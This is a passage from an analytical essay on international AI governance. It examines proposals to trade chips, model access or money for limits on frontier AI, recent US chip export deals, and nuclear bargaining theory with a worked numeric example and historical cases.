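Besides chips, states can jointly withhold access to their markets. Trager et al. (2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than firms, for meeting international standards of oversight. The proposal includes bans on importing goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions. In the basic version, each state decides whether to impose these bans. In the strong version, a state must write them into its own law before it can be certified, so every new member enlarges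 the market that outsiders lose.

In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack present their proposal as a response to the many jurisdictions that are separately writing AI rules over concerns ranging from bias to existential risk. The proposal covers only civilian AI, not systems that governments build for military or intelligence purposes.

This is closer to a sanction than to a benefit by Baldwin's test, because exporters mostly have access to foreign markets already and would keep it only if their country joined. The scheme would need no aid budget, but the participating states' own firms and consumers would have to do without the banned goods, and customs officers would have to find out where AI had entered a supply chain. If most products eventually involve AI at some stage, the penalty would be very large and very difficult to administer.

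A looser idea, usually called strategic benefit sharing, is to fit the benefit to the recipient. The United States might offer Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced chips, money or military protection in return for tighter export controls. It might offer AI systems that help mainly with defence, for example against cyberattacks or biological weapons, to a rival that stopped its most dangerous development and did not steal American model weights. The provider can also limit access by supplying an older or narrower model, monitoring its use, slowing it down or keeping the right to shut it off.

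Dennis, Manning, Clare and colleagues, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe a version for states behind the frontier. Such a state has less reason to take risks to catch up if it trusts the leader to share the gains from AI. They also report that in formal models of competition, sharing the technology itself narrows the gap, which can tempt a state into a race it would otherwise consider hopeless.

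A rival would probably want more than benefits for giving up its own advanced AI programme. Once it had stopped, it would have little protection if the leading country kept the new technology and ended the payments. It might therefore demand a share of power, such as a say in how the leading country develops and uses its strongest models. That would give the rival some security, but an American government would find it much harder to concede than money.

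### A halt that leaves existing AI in use

The most restrictive scheme comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers can make it safe. They think this might take decades.

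Under the agreement, people could keep using existing AI. Developers could train new models with less than 10^22 FLOP without approval, and with up to 10^24 FLOP if the coalition approved and monitored the run. Larger training runs would be illegal. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so hospitals and businesses could keep running it, but nobody could train another model on that scale. Anyone with more than 16 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The agreement would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence.

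The United States and China would each stop in return for the other stopping, as in ordinary arms control. Scher and colleagues suggest offering other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses in exchange for joining, and imposing economic sanctions on those that still refuse. They expect most states to join anyway, out of fear of superintelligence and under the influence of the two largest powers.

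Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would go without some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and the agreement would hurt technology companies and financial markets. A recipient would therefore have to weigh access to today's AI against future systems that might have been worth far more. This trade would appeal only to a government that takes the danger seriously. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

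| Scheme | Offerer | Recipient | Benefit | Limit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | United States and democratic allies | Member states, especially poorer ones | Model access, computing capacity, training, cash | Common safety rules for frontier AI; controls on outsiders | Expulsion; loss of frontier hardware and software |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Chip-producing states | Chip-importing states | Large purchases of advanced chips | Internationally checked oversight of frontier training | No further advanced chips until compliant |
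| Certification of jurisdictions | States with import markets | Exporting jurisdictions | Continued market access | International standards for civilian AI | Import bans |
| Strategic benefit sharing | United States | Allies, rivals and states behind the frontier | Whatever suits the recipient | Export controls, or an end to high-risk development | Withdrawal of the benefit |
| Draft superintelligence agreement | United States and China | Other states | Security; infrastructure for permitted AI | No training above 10^24 FLOP; no research towards superintelligence | Sanctions; disruption of forbidden projects |

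### What each form of benefit costs and is worth

Dennis and colleagues sort the possible benefits into resources for developing AI, access to finished models, and money. They focus mainly on how to spread the gains from AI, but their categories also help identify what one side could offer in a bargain.

Development resources include compute, data, technical training and information about how to build models. Compute is the most expensive of these. OpenAI used an estimated $78 million worth of compute to train GPT-4, and leading developers may spend as much as $1 billion on a single training run by 2027. Sending chips abroad also leaves fewer for the offerer's own developers, and might help the recipient become a competitor or build something dangerous. Giving the recipient time on chips in the offerer's data centres is more flexible, because the offerer can increase or withdraw access as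 needed.

A poor country could do little with a large shipment of chips without enough electricity, engineers and internet connections. Only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Training programmes would fill part of the gap, although their graduates may leave. By one count from 2022, only a fifth of AI researchers trained in India stayed there. Middle powers are in a better position, since many can pay for the rest of a data centre and may mainly lack advanced chips. Dennis and colleagues noted in January 2025 that companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were already trying to reach the frontier. A rival under export controls would value the chips most, but it is also the country the offerer is least willing to supply.

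Access to models costs the offerer less, at least on a modest scale. The provider pays for the computing behind each answer but gains users and perhaps a lasting share of a growing market. Most countries can already buy this access, so the offer amounts to a discount. That discount could still matter a great deal in a poor country. In January 2025, a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Moderate use of one of Anthropic's models through the company's API cost about $18 a month, or 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia, though prices were falling.

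A middle power can usually afford to subscribe to an AI model, and may worry more that a foreign company could switch off a model its public services depend on. Access would be new for a rival, since in January 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from their services. But China has its own capable models, and its government would have reason not to send sensitive questions to an American data centre.

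Money is the most flexible benefit, because the recipient can spend it on anything, including AI or clinics. It is probably worth most to poor countries and least to the Gulf states, which are already rich. Its cost is also the most visible to taxpayers in the country offering it. In 2023, only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid. Dennis and colleagues consider ways to tie the payments to AI companies' profits. Under the Windfall Clause, a proposal from 2019, AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold. Alternatively, a public fund could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad, so that payments would rise as AI became more valuable.

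Giving cash to a poor country is therefore fairly safe, but such a country usually has no frontier AI programme to restrain. The countries whose restraint would matter most are likely to ask for chips or influence, which are riskier to give. Whoever makes the offer can only partly avoid this risk, for example by renting computing time to a middle power instead of selling it chips.

Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with internet cables, cell towers and other basic infrastructure, which they consider useful and low-risk. This makes good sense as aid but is weak as one side of a conditional exchange, because the offerer can't take back a cable it has laid. The sums committed so far are also far smaller than the $10 billion a year, in 1950 dollars, that McMahon wanted. The US Export-Import Bank authorised nearly $8 million to help other countries buy American AI between January 2020 and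 September 2023, and an American partnership on AI for developing countries pledged $100 million.

### Dependence and unequal bargaining power

Many critics who take a development perspective worry about the recipient countries. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) expect benefit sharing to strengthen the United States and China, because each will use it to win allies against the other. They argue that the word "sharing" can disguise dependence. Poorer countries want to control the technology and build their own AI industries, which a subsidised subscription to a foreign model does not let them do.

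Earlier efforts to share benefits internationally seem to offer little encouragement for these proposals. Countries have supplied genetic material for medical research under international agreements, but they have usually failed to get the resulting pandemic products in return. The United Nations declared that space exploration should benefit all humankind, but most poorer countries still have little part in the space economy.

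Dennis and colleagues describe how a bargain that looks fair could become coercive. A government might adopt a foreign model in its schools, tax offices and clinics and, after some years, find it hard to do without. The supplier's government could then threaten to cut off access over an unrelated policy. The contract can also harm the recipient by obliging it to use one company's cloud services or forbidding it to develop a competing model. Even rules with a real safety purpose can entrench the power of the states that wrote them, and Dennis and colleagues cite the lasting resentment over the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example.

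One reply is to give recipients more say at the start. O'Keefe wants the countries that receive benefits to decide which ones they find attractive and to help shape the whole agreement. That would be a change from current practice. Dennis and colleagues cite a United Nations study of seven international AI initiatives, which found that the G7 countries took part in all of them and 118 countries took part in none. Wiaterek and Snoeij focus instead on the bargaining power poorer countries already have. They suggest that India, for example, which is OpenAI's second-largest market, could demand access to frontier systems and the means to develop its own.

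These replies help with the terms of the bargain but do not resolve the underlying conflict. A conditional exchange can enforce a limit only if the recipient would miss the benefit, so it requires some dependence. A country that used its benefits to build a complete AI industry would no longer need the supplier and, unless something else held it to the limit, could abandon the condition. O'Keefe, considering the offerer's side of this problem, warns against a design that lets a state leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights.

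The reasonable aim is to prevent the supplier from abusing this dependence. An agreement could list the breaches that justify a cut-off and let a body in which recipients have votes decide whether a breach has occurred. The IAEA's board, which includes many countries without nuclear weapons, has a similar role in the agency's own assistance. Such a rule would protect a recipient that kept to the limit from losing its models in a trade dispute. It would also make the offer more believable, but the leading state would have to give up some of the influence that attracts it to benefit sharing.

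### What the leading state gains

The opposite criticism is that the side offering the benefits gets too little. JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a commentary from Harvard Law School that supports Chips for Peace, asks what the United States would gain from giving its most advanced technology to other countries. Less developed states might contribute nothing in return or, in the worst case, use the technology against the United States or its allies.

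The commentary answers that if the United States doesn't make an offer, China may make one and form its own group. This is a plausible reason to share AI but a weaker reason to attach limits, because each safety condition makes the American offer less attractive than a Chinese one without conditions. A government that mainly wants influence will be tempted to drop the conditions.

O'Keefe and Belfield argue that the offerer gains protection against accidents and misuse that could cross borders. Belfield also worries about "compute havens", countries that would attract developers by leaving them unregulated, much as tax havens attract money. On this view, even a state with no frontier developer can offer a promise not to host one on lax terms. Such a state gives up little today by making that promise, so it may accept modest benefits in return. How much safety the offerer gains depends on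 how many developers would otherwise have moved.

Choosing whom to invite is harder. The JOLT Digest article proposes including countries that could become technologically independent, even if they don't share American values, because leaving them out might produce a rival bloc. That seems right for limiting dangerous AI, since a group of friendly states would mostly restrain the countries least likely to cause trouble. O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely, partly because of fears about Chinese spying.

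### The conditions in actual chip deals

The United States has been sending AI technology abroad on other terms. In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. According to the White House, the Emirates agreed to bring their security rules closer to American ones and to stop American technology from being diverted. They also promised to invest in data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates.

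That November, the US Commerce Department approved exports to two state-backed Gulf companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met strict security and reporting requirements.

These deals resemble the earlier example of a chip sale with a ban on resale, because they limit where the chips go and who can use them. The announced terms don't cap the size of a training run or require G42 and Humain to test their models for dangerous capabilities. The deals are also unusual compared with the nuclear offers, because the recipients pay full price and invest in the offerer's economy. The reporting requirements could still become useful, because a government that already knows where the chips are could more easily add a limit on training later.

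The American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025, is similar. Groups of companies put together packages of chips, cloud services, models, security measures and applications, and the government supports the ones it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The companies must comply with American export controls and with rules about who may use the products. The order's stated purpose is to spread American technology and reduce other countries' dependence on technology from America's adversaries. The order does not call for buyers' governments to limit their own AI development.

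Dennis and colleagues mention an earlier, somewhat broader American rule from January 2025 that put conditions on exports of advanced model weights as well as chips. It too dealt mainly with security and with who received the technology. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before most of its requirements applied.

Sales to China show most clearly how the policy differs from the proposals. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision* (January 2026) reported that Trump had cleared Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to Chinese customers, with the US government taking a 25% cut. Under the Commerce Department's rules that month, a laboratory in the United States must test the chips, sales to China may not exceed half the volume sold to American customers, and buyers must show that they have adequate security and will not put the chips to military use.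 The ban on military use comes closest to a limit on dangerous development, but a civilian company could comply with it and still use the chips to train a model capable of serious harm.

The decision also weakens Belfield's reply about China. He argued that a Secure Chips Agreement would offer Beijing a way out of a complete ban. Once Beijing can buy H200s in return for a fee, safety rules look like an extra condition on something it can already get. A government that wants to trade chips for restraint needs to do so before it relaxes its controls for other reasons.

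American officials and executives disagree about these sales, but neither side in the main argument proposes exchanging them for limits on AI. At a conference in September 2025, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said he judged success against China by market share, a standard that favours selling widely (Axios, *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*, 2025). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that chips might be America's only remaining advantage and that the government should protect it. He later compared the H200 sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026).

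The comparison is too strong, because chips, like reactors, have many peaceful uses. But it conveys Amodei's view that no fee or condition would make the sale safe. His company, Anthropic, has argued more generally that democracies have a substantial lead in compute and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in this policy, just as Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips.

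### Offers in September 2026

By September 2026, the idea of slowing AI down had reached official talks. The Center for American Progress, an American policy institute, urged the United States and China to use a planned dialogue that month to share their worries about losing control of AI models and discuss how to moderate the speed of development. It did not expect a treaty. After Trump met President Xi Jinping later in the month, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and further talks. Either country could use these arrangements to offer the other a benefit for accepting a limit on AI, but the arrangements themselves don't provide one.

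Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, also relies on reciprocity. As the news agency ANI summarised it, the essay calls for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. Neither company was paying the other to accept a limit, so this is closer to arms control than to Chips for Peace.

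If the American government wanted China to accept limits on AI, chips would be the obvious thing to offer in exchange. It has already approved sales of the H200 to China, so it would have to offer newer chips. It could instead make the existing sales conditional on a limit, but Beijing would probably see that as a threat to take away what it already had.

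## What price a state would accept

Whether newer chips would be enough for Beijing depends on what its leaders think they would lose by accepting a limit. The political scientist William Spaniel took up the same question for nuclear weapons in 2009, after watching President Obama urge Iran to accept concessions in exchange for ending its nuclear programme. Spaniel thought such a deal was hopeless because strong states usually have no reason to make concessions to weak ones, and he set out to prove this in a paper. He recalls in *Bargaining over the Bomb* that he reached the opposite conclusion when he worked through the mathematics.

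### Butter-for-bombs agreements

*The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel 2019) models endlessly repeated bargaining between a state that could build nuclear weapons and a rival that would suffer if it did. The state does not build, and the rival offers nothing, if the weapons cost too much to be worth building or if the rival can credibly threaten a preventive war, meaning an attack to stop the weapons before they exist. If the state would gain by building and the rival would not go to war to stop it, the rival immediately offers concessions worth about as much as the programme, and the state accepts.

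The United States was probably in this range with North Korea in 1994. President Clinton seriously considered air strikes on the reactor at Yongbyon. His officials estimated that the resulting war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops and cost $61 billion (cited in Benson and Wen, 2010, *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament*). The administration offered North Korea inducements instead.

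These agreements can last because building weapons uses up resources that the two sides could otherwise share. *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (Duck of Minerva, 2012), a blog post about Spaniel's work, explains that because building is costly, the rival can offer the state less than it would have to offer one that already had the bomb. The state still gets more than it would if nobody thought it could build one.

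### A worked example

The following illustration uses invented numbers and is much simpler than Spaniel's model. A recipient that builds pays a cost c once and gains an advantage a in every later period. The weight it gives to the next period, compared with the present one, is d. With d = 0.9, a gain of 10 next year counts as 9 today. Building is therefore worth d·a/(1−d) − c in total. If the recipient holds back, it gets a payment x in every period, starting now, which is worth x/(1−d). It accepts the payments if

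x ≥ d·a − (1−d)·c

With a = 10, c = 40 and d = 0.9, building is worth 90 − 40 = 50, and the lowest acceptable payment is 9 − 4 = 5 per period. Suppose the offerer gives the future the same weight and would lose 10 in every later period if the recipient built. It would pay up to 9 per period, so any payment between 5 and 9 leaves both better off.

The gap of 4 is the cost of building, spread over all the periods. Before subtracting that cost, the recipient's gain from the weapon equals the offerer's loss. If building cost nothing, the recipient would demand 9, the most the offerer would pay, leaving nothing to bargain over. At a cost of 90 or more, the recipient would not build even without a payment. A very cheap route to the bomb can therefore be a disadvantage in a negotiation. *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (Spaniel 2016) concludes that policies that make weapons more expensive to build often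 leave both sides better off, sometimes including the state that might have built them.

A single payment of 50 would be worth as much to the recipient as 5 per period forever, but the recipient could take the money and still build, gaining another 50 for a total of 100. With instalments, it would have to give up the remaining payments to build. The offerer also has a reason to keep paying. If it stopped, it would save 50, but the recipient would then build and the offerer would lose 90. The arrangement assumes that the offerer notices a breach and stops paying. If the recipient could collect one payment while already building, the minimum it would accept would rise to about 5.6 per period.

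Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, reach a similar conclusion about a state that demands concessions under threat of war. When neither side can bind itself, a continuous stream of transfers works better than a lump sum, and the peace can hold even if the transfers change the balance of power. But the peace may fail if the parties are risk-averse (willing to accept a somewhat worse outcome to avoid a gamble), as most governments probably are about their own survival.

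### Why some states build anyway

If mutually beneficial deals usually exist, it is puzzling that any state builds the bomb. One of Spaniel's explanations is that a rival may not know how capable the other state is, or how far its programme has got, and so may gamble on a low offer that the state rejects.

The recipient may also expect to lose the ability to build, and can foresee that the payments will stop once it does. In the worked example, a recipient with only one chance to build would want the full 50 before that chance passed, and an offerer that could afford 5 a year might not be able to raise it. Spaniel (2015), in *Arms Negotiation, War Exhaustion, and the Credibility of Preventive War*, describes this problem when a rival cannot credibly threaten war now but will be able to later. His example is the origins of the Cold War, so the problem may partly explain why Moscow rejected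 the 1946 plan. A government that expects tighter chip controls, or expects a rival's AI to become strong enough to stop it from building its own, would have a similar reason to build soon.

Historical evidence gives Spaniel's theory some support but does not prove it. Spaniel (2019), in *Do Nuclear Agreements Work?*, says that more than five times as many states could have developed nuclear weapons as did, and credits agreements with the difference. This probably gives agreements too much credit, because some of those states never wanted the bomb and others had an ally's protection. His chapter on the diplomacy of these deals covers Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine, Egypt, South Korea, Australia and Japan. The last three were Cold War allies of the United States, and may have cared more about American protection than about economic benefits. South Korea, for example, tried to acquire a plutonium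 capability in the early 1970s to stop American troops from leaving.

### What AI changes

Nuclear weapons produce no income, and a state that gives them up under the Non-Proliferation Treaty can keep its nuclear power stations. A limit on frontier AI might also deprive the recipient of new medicines and faster economic growth. Suppose these civilian gains are worth 6 in every later period. The recipient then gives up 16 instead of 10, and its minimum rises to 0.9 × 16 − 4 = 10.4. The offerer would still pay only 9, so no deal is possible. Better negotiation would not change this, because the recipient's AI now produces more value than the two sides would save by preventing it.

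But advanced AI might also harm the state that builds it, for example if engineers lose control of the system. If the recipient expects harm worth 3 per later period, its net gain from building falls from 16 to 13. The minimum payment it would accept is then 7.7, and a deal is possible again.

The offerer may also be able to pay with something that costs it very little to provide, such as another copy of a model that a company has already trained. If the benefit is worth twice as much to the recipient as it costs the offerer, the offerer can meet even the minimum of 10.4 at a cost of 5.2.

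| What building brings the recipient | Recipient's minimum | Cost to the offerer | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military advantage of 10 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| The same, plus civilian gains of 6 | 10.4 | 10.4 | No |
| The same, less expected harm of 3 | 7.7 | 7.7 | Yes |
| Military advantage and civilian gains, with a benefit worth twice its cost | 10.4 | 5.2 | Yes |

### Disagreements about the numbers

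Researchers disagree most about the military advantage. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and Dario Amodei has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". If they are right, a value of 10 for this advantage is far too low. Suppose the advantage to the recipient and the loss to the offerer were both 100, with no civilian gains. The recipient would accept no less than 86, and the offerer would offer no more than 90. A deal would still be possible, but a small misjudgement by either side would prevent it, and the offerer would have a much stronger reason to attack instead.

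Some analysts fear that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles or build a perfect missile defence, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) recount in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The political scientist James Fearon is more sceptical, and thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts, even by a superintelligence. Others expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. *The Manhattan Trap* adds that if AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive advantage. Losing the race would then be much less frightening, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI*.

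A government's price depends on what its leaders believe, whether or not they are right. President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests he would want a very high price. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so its price may be lower than Americans tend to assume.

The civilian gains are also uncertain. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that governments would expect unrestricted AI to raise economic growth substantially and for a long time. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think that if nobody agrees to slow down, a decade will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress. Fearon and the defence analyst Paul Scharre object that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before anyone benefits. If that keeps the civilian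 gains below about 4.4 per period, the deal in the example is still acceptable without any expected harm. The gains forgone also depend on the breadth of the limit. If existing AI stays in use, as Scher and colleagues propose, the recipient gives up only the gains from future models.

Estimates of the harm are the least settled, and the result is very sensitive to them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Pausing becomes each state's best choice once the cost of losing control is high enough relative to the value of winning safely. The authors put the chance of catastrophe from racing at 15%, which is their own judgement based on surveys of researchers. The median forecast of human extinction in these surveys was around 5%, but many researchers gave at least a 10% chance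 to extremely bad outcomes. The authors acknowledge that the surveys are highly uncertain. Two of the seven authors are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

In the worked example, the expected harm of 3 comes from a 15% chance of losing 20 in every later period. If the recipient thought the chance was 5%, the expected harm would be 1, the lowest payment it would accept would be 9.5, and there would be no deal. A deal becomes possible once the recipient puts the chance at about 8%. Two governments could therefore read the same surveys and disagree about whether a payment of 9 was enough.

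Expected harm lowers the price only if the recipient can avoid that harm by holding back. If another country will build the dangerous system anyway, the recipient may suffer the harm whatever it does, and its minimum returns to 10.4. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the temptation to race is strongest when two states are nearly level. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states may race even when they expect to lose overall, because coming second looks worse. It proposes changing the payoffs, which a payment for restraint could help to do. But many proposals for sharing AI benefits let the offerer continue its own development, so a recipient that mainly feared the offerer's AI would get little protection from limiting its own.

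Governments may become more worried about AI, and would then accept a lower price for limiting it. Finke assumes that governments willing to negotiate a limit would take AI as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s, and notes that leading figures in AI from the United States and China have signed a statement comparing the two risks. Their support is useful evidence, but finance and defence ministries may value the technology differently from scientists and executives. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

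The assumption that a benefit is worth twice what it costs to provide is the easiest to test, because recipients can say what they would pay. It is probably too optimistic for ordinary access to models, which most countries can already buy and which still uses the provider's chips. A copy of the model weights would come closer to that ratio, but it is also the riskiest benefit to give.

No single price would suit every country, because the cost of building differs so much between them. The United States and China have already paid for much of what they need, and their companies are building data centres for commercial reasons. If the remaining cost were 10 instead of 40, the minimum acceptable payment would rise from 7.7 to 10.7, which is again too much for the offerer. A poor country with no prospect of reaching the frontier needs no payment to stay out of the race, although an offerer might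 still want to pay it not to host someone else's project.

### Nuclear programmes as bargaining chips

Much of the historical evidence about prices comes from states that used an unfinished nuclear programme as a bargaining chip. In *Atomic Leverage*, the political scientist Tristan Volpe (2017) studies when they succeeded. He focuses on nuclear latency, the capacity to produce nuclear weapons without having them. A state with too little latency can't credibly threaten to build a bomb, while one with too much can't convincingly promise not to. Volpe finds a "sweet spot" around the point at which a state becomes able to produce fissile material.

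Japan is the clearest success in Volpe's *Proliferation Persuasion* (2015). According to Volpe, Japan first tried to use the threat of acquiring nuclear weapons as leverage in 1957, but failed because its nuclear technology was too undeveloped. In the 1960s, Japanese leaders linked their nuclear choices to the return of Okinawa, which the United States had controlled since the Second World War. After five years of negotiations, Japan promised to remain non-nuclear and regained the island in 1972. The promise was believable because Japan's nuclear programme was civilian and already under safeguards and supply contracts.

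North Korea began producing plutonium as it was losing Soviet support, and demanded a package of concessions in 1993. The talks stalled until it offered to give up its plutonium capacity in return for energy subsidies. That offer became the basis of the 1994 Agreed Framework. North Korea had much less success bargaining after it produced more plutonium and tested a bomb in 2006. The United States imposed sanctions and refused to make substantial concessions until North Korea had disabled its programme.

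Iran's best chance to trade limits on its enrichment programme for benefits came from 2003 to 2005, when the programme was alarming but not yet advanced. European governments offered a security assurance to see whether Iran would stop, but its promises were too weak and the talks broke down. In 2009, with a much larger programme, Iran backed out of a plan to exchange enriched uranium for reactor fuel, and faced more sanctions. It reached a temporary deal in 2013, but only after years of sanctions and political changes in Tehran. By then it had to accept burdensome restrictions for fairly modest rewards.

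Volpe's explanation fits these cases well, although it is easier to call a promise strong after it has led to an agreement. Not all of the cases involve an economic reward. Japan wanted territory, and Iran mainly wanted relief from sanctions, which by Baldwin's test is the removal of a punishment. North Korea in 1994 is closest to a conditional exchange, and its government badly needed the energy.

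Volpe observes that nuclear programmes gain supporters as they mature, including scientists who want to keep their budgets and officers who expect to use the weapons. If AI programmes follow the same pattern, it would be better to make an offer before a country's programme is far advanced. The United States and China are already past that stage, but a middle power that has bought chips and has not yet trained a frontier model may not be. The right moment would also be harder to recognise than in the nuclear case, because AI has no clear equivalent to the first production of fissile material.

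### States that want something other than money

A government that fears invasion may not care about reactors or cheap software. Other governments want nuclear weapons for prestige, or because giving them up would be politically disastrous at home. Benson and Wen combine these motives into one number, the value a state puts on having the weapons. If that value is high enough, buying the state off costs more than it is worth to the other side, which then either attacks or accepts the weapons. They think this was true of China in the early 1960s, which wanted great-power status, influence among communist states and a defence against both superpowers. The United States explored a joint strike with the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union refused, and the United States decided to accept a Chinese bomb.

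One reply is that a bargain is possible whatever a state's motives, as long as the other side can offer something that satisfies them. The inducements in Benson and Wen's model include security assurances and diplomatic recognition as well as money, and they note that protection from a nuclear ally provides many of the benefits of having the bomb without the expense. This is a good defence of bargaining in general, but it implies that economic benefits alone will often not be enough.

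The United States could offer protection to Taiwan or a Gulf state in return for limits on AI. China has no comparable protector, and it would most want protection from the United States itself. Economic benefits might make an agreement more attractive to Beijing, but the United States would probably also have to accept limits on its own AI.

A limit on AI would hurt developers and their investors, but the payment would normally go to the government. Finke expects these companies to work hard to get any restrictions relaxed. A government could share the money with them, but then the price would have to cover their losses as well as its own.

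### Rewarding dangerous programmes

If states can earn money by stopping a dangerous programme, they have a reason to start one. In 1975, the Central Intelligence Agency predicted that more countries would exploit being close to having a nuclear bomb. In 1979, American diplomats suspected that Pakistan wanted nuclear technology partly as a bargaining chip. Volpe recounts that in 2015 Saudi Arabia sought leverage in talks about a defence treaty by promising to match Iran's enrichment capability.

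Benson and Wen find that, in their model, a state does not profit from building weapons with certainty just to give them up for payment. If it were sure of being paid, it would save the cost of building them. But if its rival knew that it had built nothing, the rival would have no reason to pay. This is only partly reassuring, because a state can still profit from uncertainty. It may get an offer by keeping its rival guessing, and a state with little interest in weapons can pass itself off as determined. They regard North Korea before its 2006 test as an example of successful ambiguity.

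Volpe's findings also suggest that extortion has limits, since North Korea and Iran met more resistance as they came closer to a bomb. North Korea tried to get the United States to buy out its missile programme, but failed. But a state has to develop some dangerous technology to reach the point where it can bargain best, so it still has an incentive to start.

The incentive to start a project just to bargain with it may be stronger for AI than for nuclear technology. A government that builds an enrichment plant for this purpose wastes a lot of money if nobody makes an offer, but a national AI laboratory can still sell its products, so using it as a threat costs little extra. Whoever makes the offer would also struggle to tell which projects were started only for bargaining, because every recipient has a reason to exaggerate the profits it is giving up and hide its own fears about the technology.

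The side making the offer could reduce the incentive to start a programme just to be paid to stop it. It could publish its terms in advance and pay countries that have not started a programme at the same rate as those that have. That would be expensive if many countries qualified. A uniform rate would also be too low for the states with the most advanced programmes, which have the most to give up.

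## Whether the benefit spreads the danger

Many of the benefits that might persuade a recipient to accept limits are pieces of the technology itself, such as a reactor, a shipment of chips or a copy of a model. Under the separation premise, such a benefit must raise the recipient's welfare without shortening its route to the forbidden capability. One way to test this is to compare the recipient's breakout time with and without the benefit. If a country is five years from a bomb today, and a research reactor and the engineers trained to run it would bring that down to three, the offerer would lose two years of warning by providing them.

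Hardly any technical help passes a strict version of this test, since even a physics course saves a weapons programme some time. In practice, an offerer can tolerate giving a weapons programme some help if the remaining breakout time is still comfortably longer than the offerer needs to notice a breach and respond. The offerer should also compare the deal with what the recipient would have had without it, since a reactor that another supplier was about to sell anyway does not shorten the breakout time.

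Leakage also raises the price of restraint, because a recipient that can build more cheaply will want more in return for holding back. In the earlier worked example, building cost the recipient 40, and it would hold back for 5 per period. If the benefit cut the cost of building to 20, the recipient would want 7. If it cut the cost to nothing, the recipient would want 9, the most the offerer could afford to pay.

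### What Atoms for Peace supplied

In the decades after Eisenhower's 1953 speech, the United States exported more than 25 tons of highly enriched uranium to about 30 countries, mostly as fuel for research reactors. The Soviet Union exported more than 11 tons. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, so the exports contained enough for several hundred bombs, though much of the American material went to allies.

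The IAEA also ran its own aid programme, called technical cooperation. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) reports that the programme provided more than 12,500 person-years of training between 1958 and 2006, and spent $114 million on 890 projects in 2010. Most of these projects, such as radiation treatment for cancer and research on crops, had little to do with weapons. But a former IAEA inspector told Brown and Kaplow that all the uranium in Pakistan's weapons programme came from sources that the agency's projects had developed. If this one official's recollection is right, the agency's aid helped Pakistan find uranium for its bombs while the agency was inspecting the country's civilian uranium.

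India is the hardest case for defenders of the policy. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply it with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States supplied the heavy water. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement did not provide for IAEA inspections. India then built a reprocessing plant and used it to separate plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel. In May 1974 it used that plutonium in a nuclear device, which it exploded under the Rajasthan desert.

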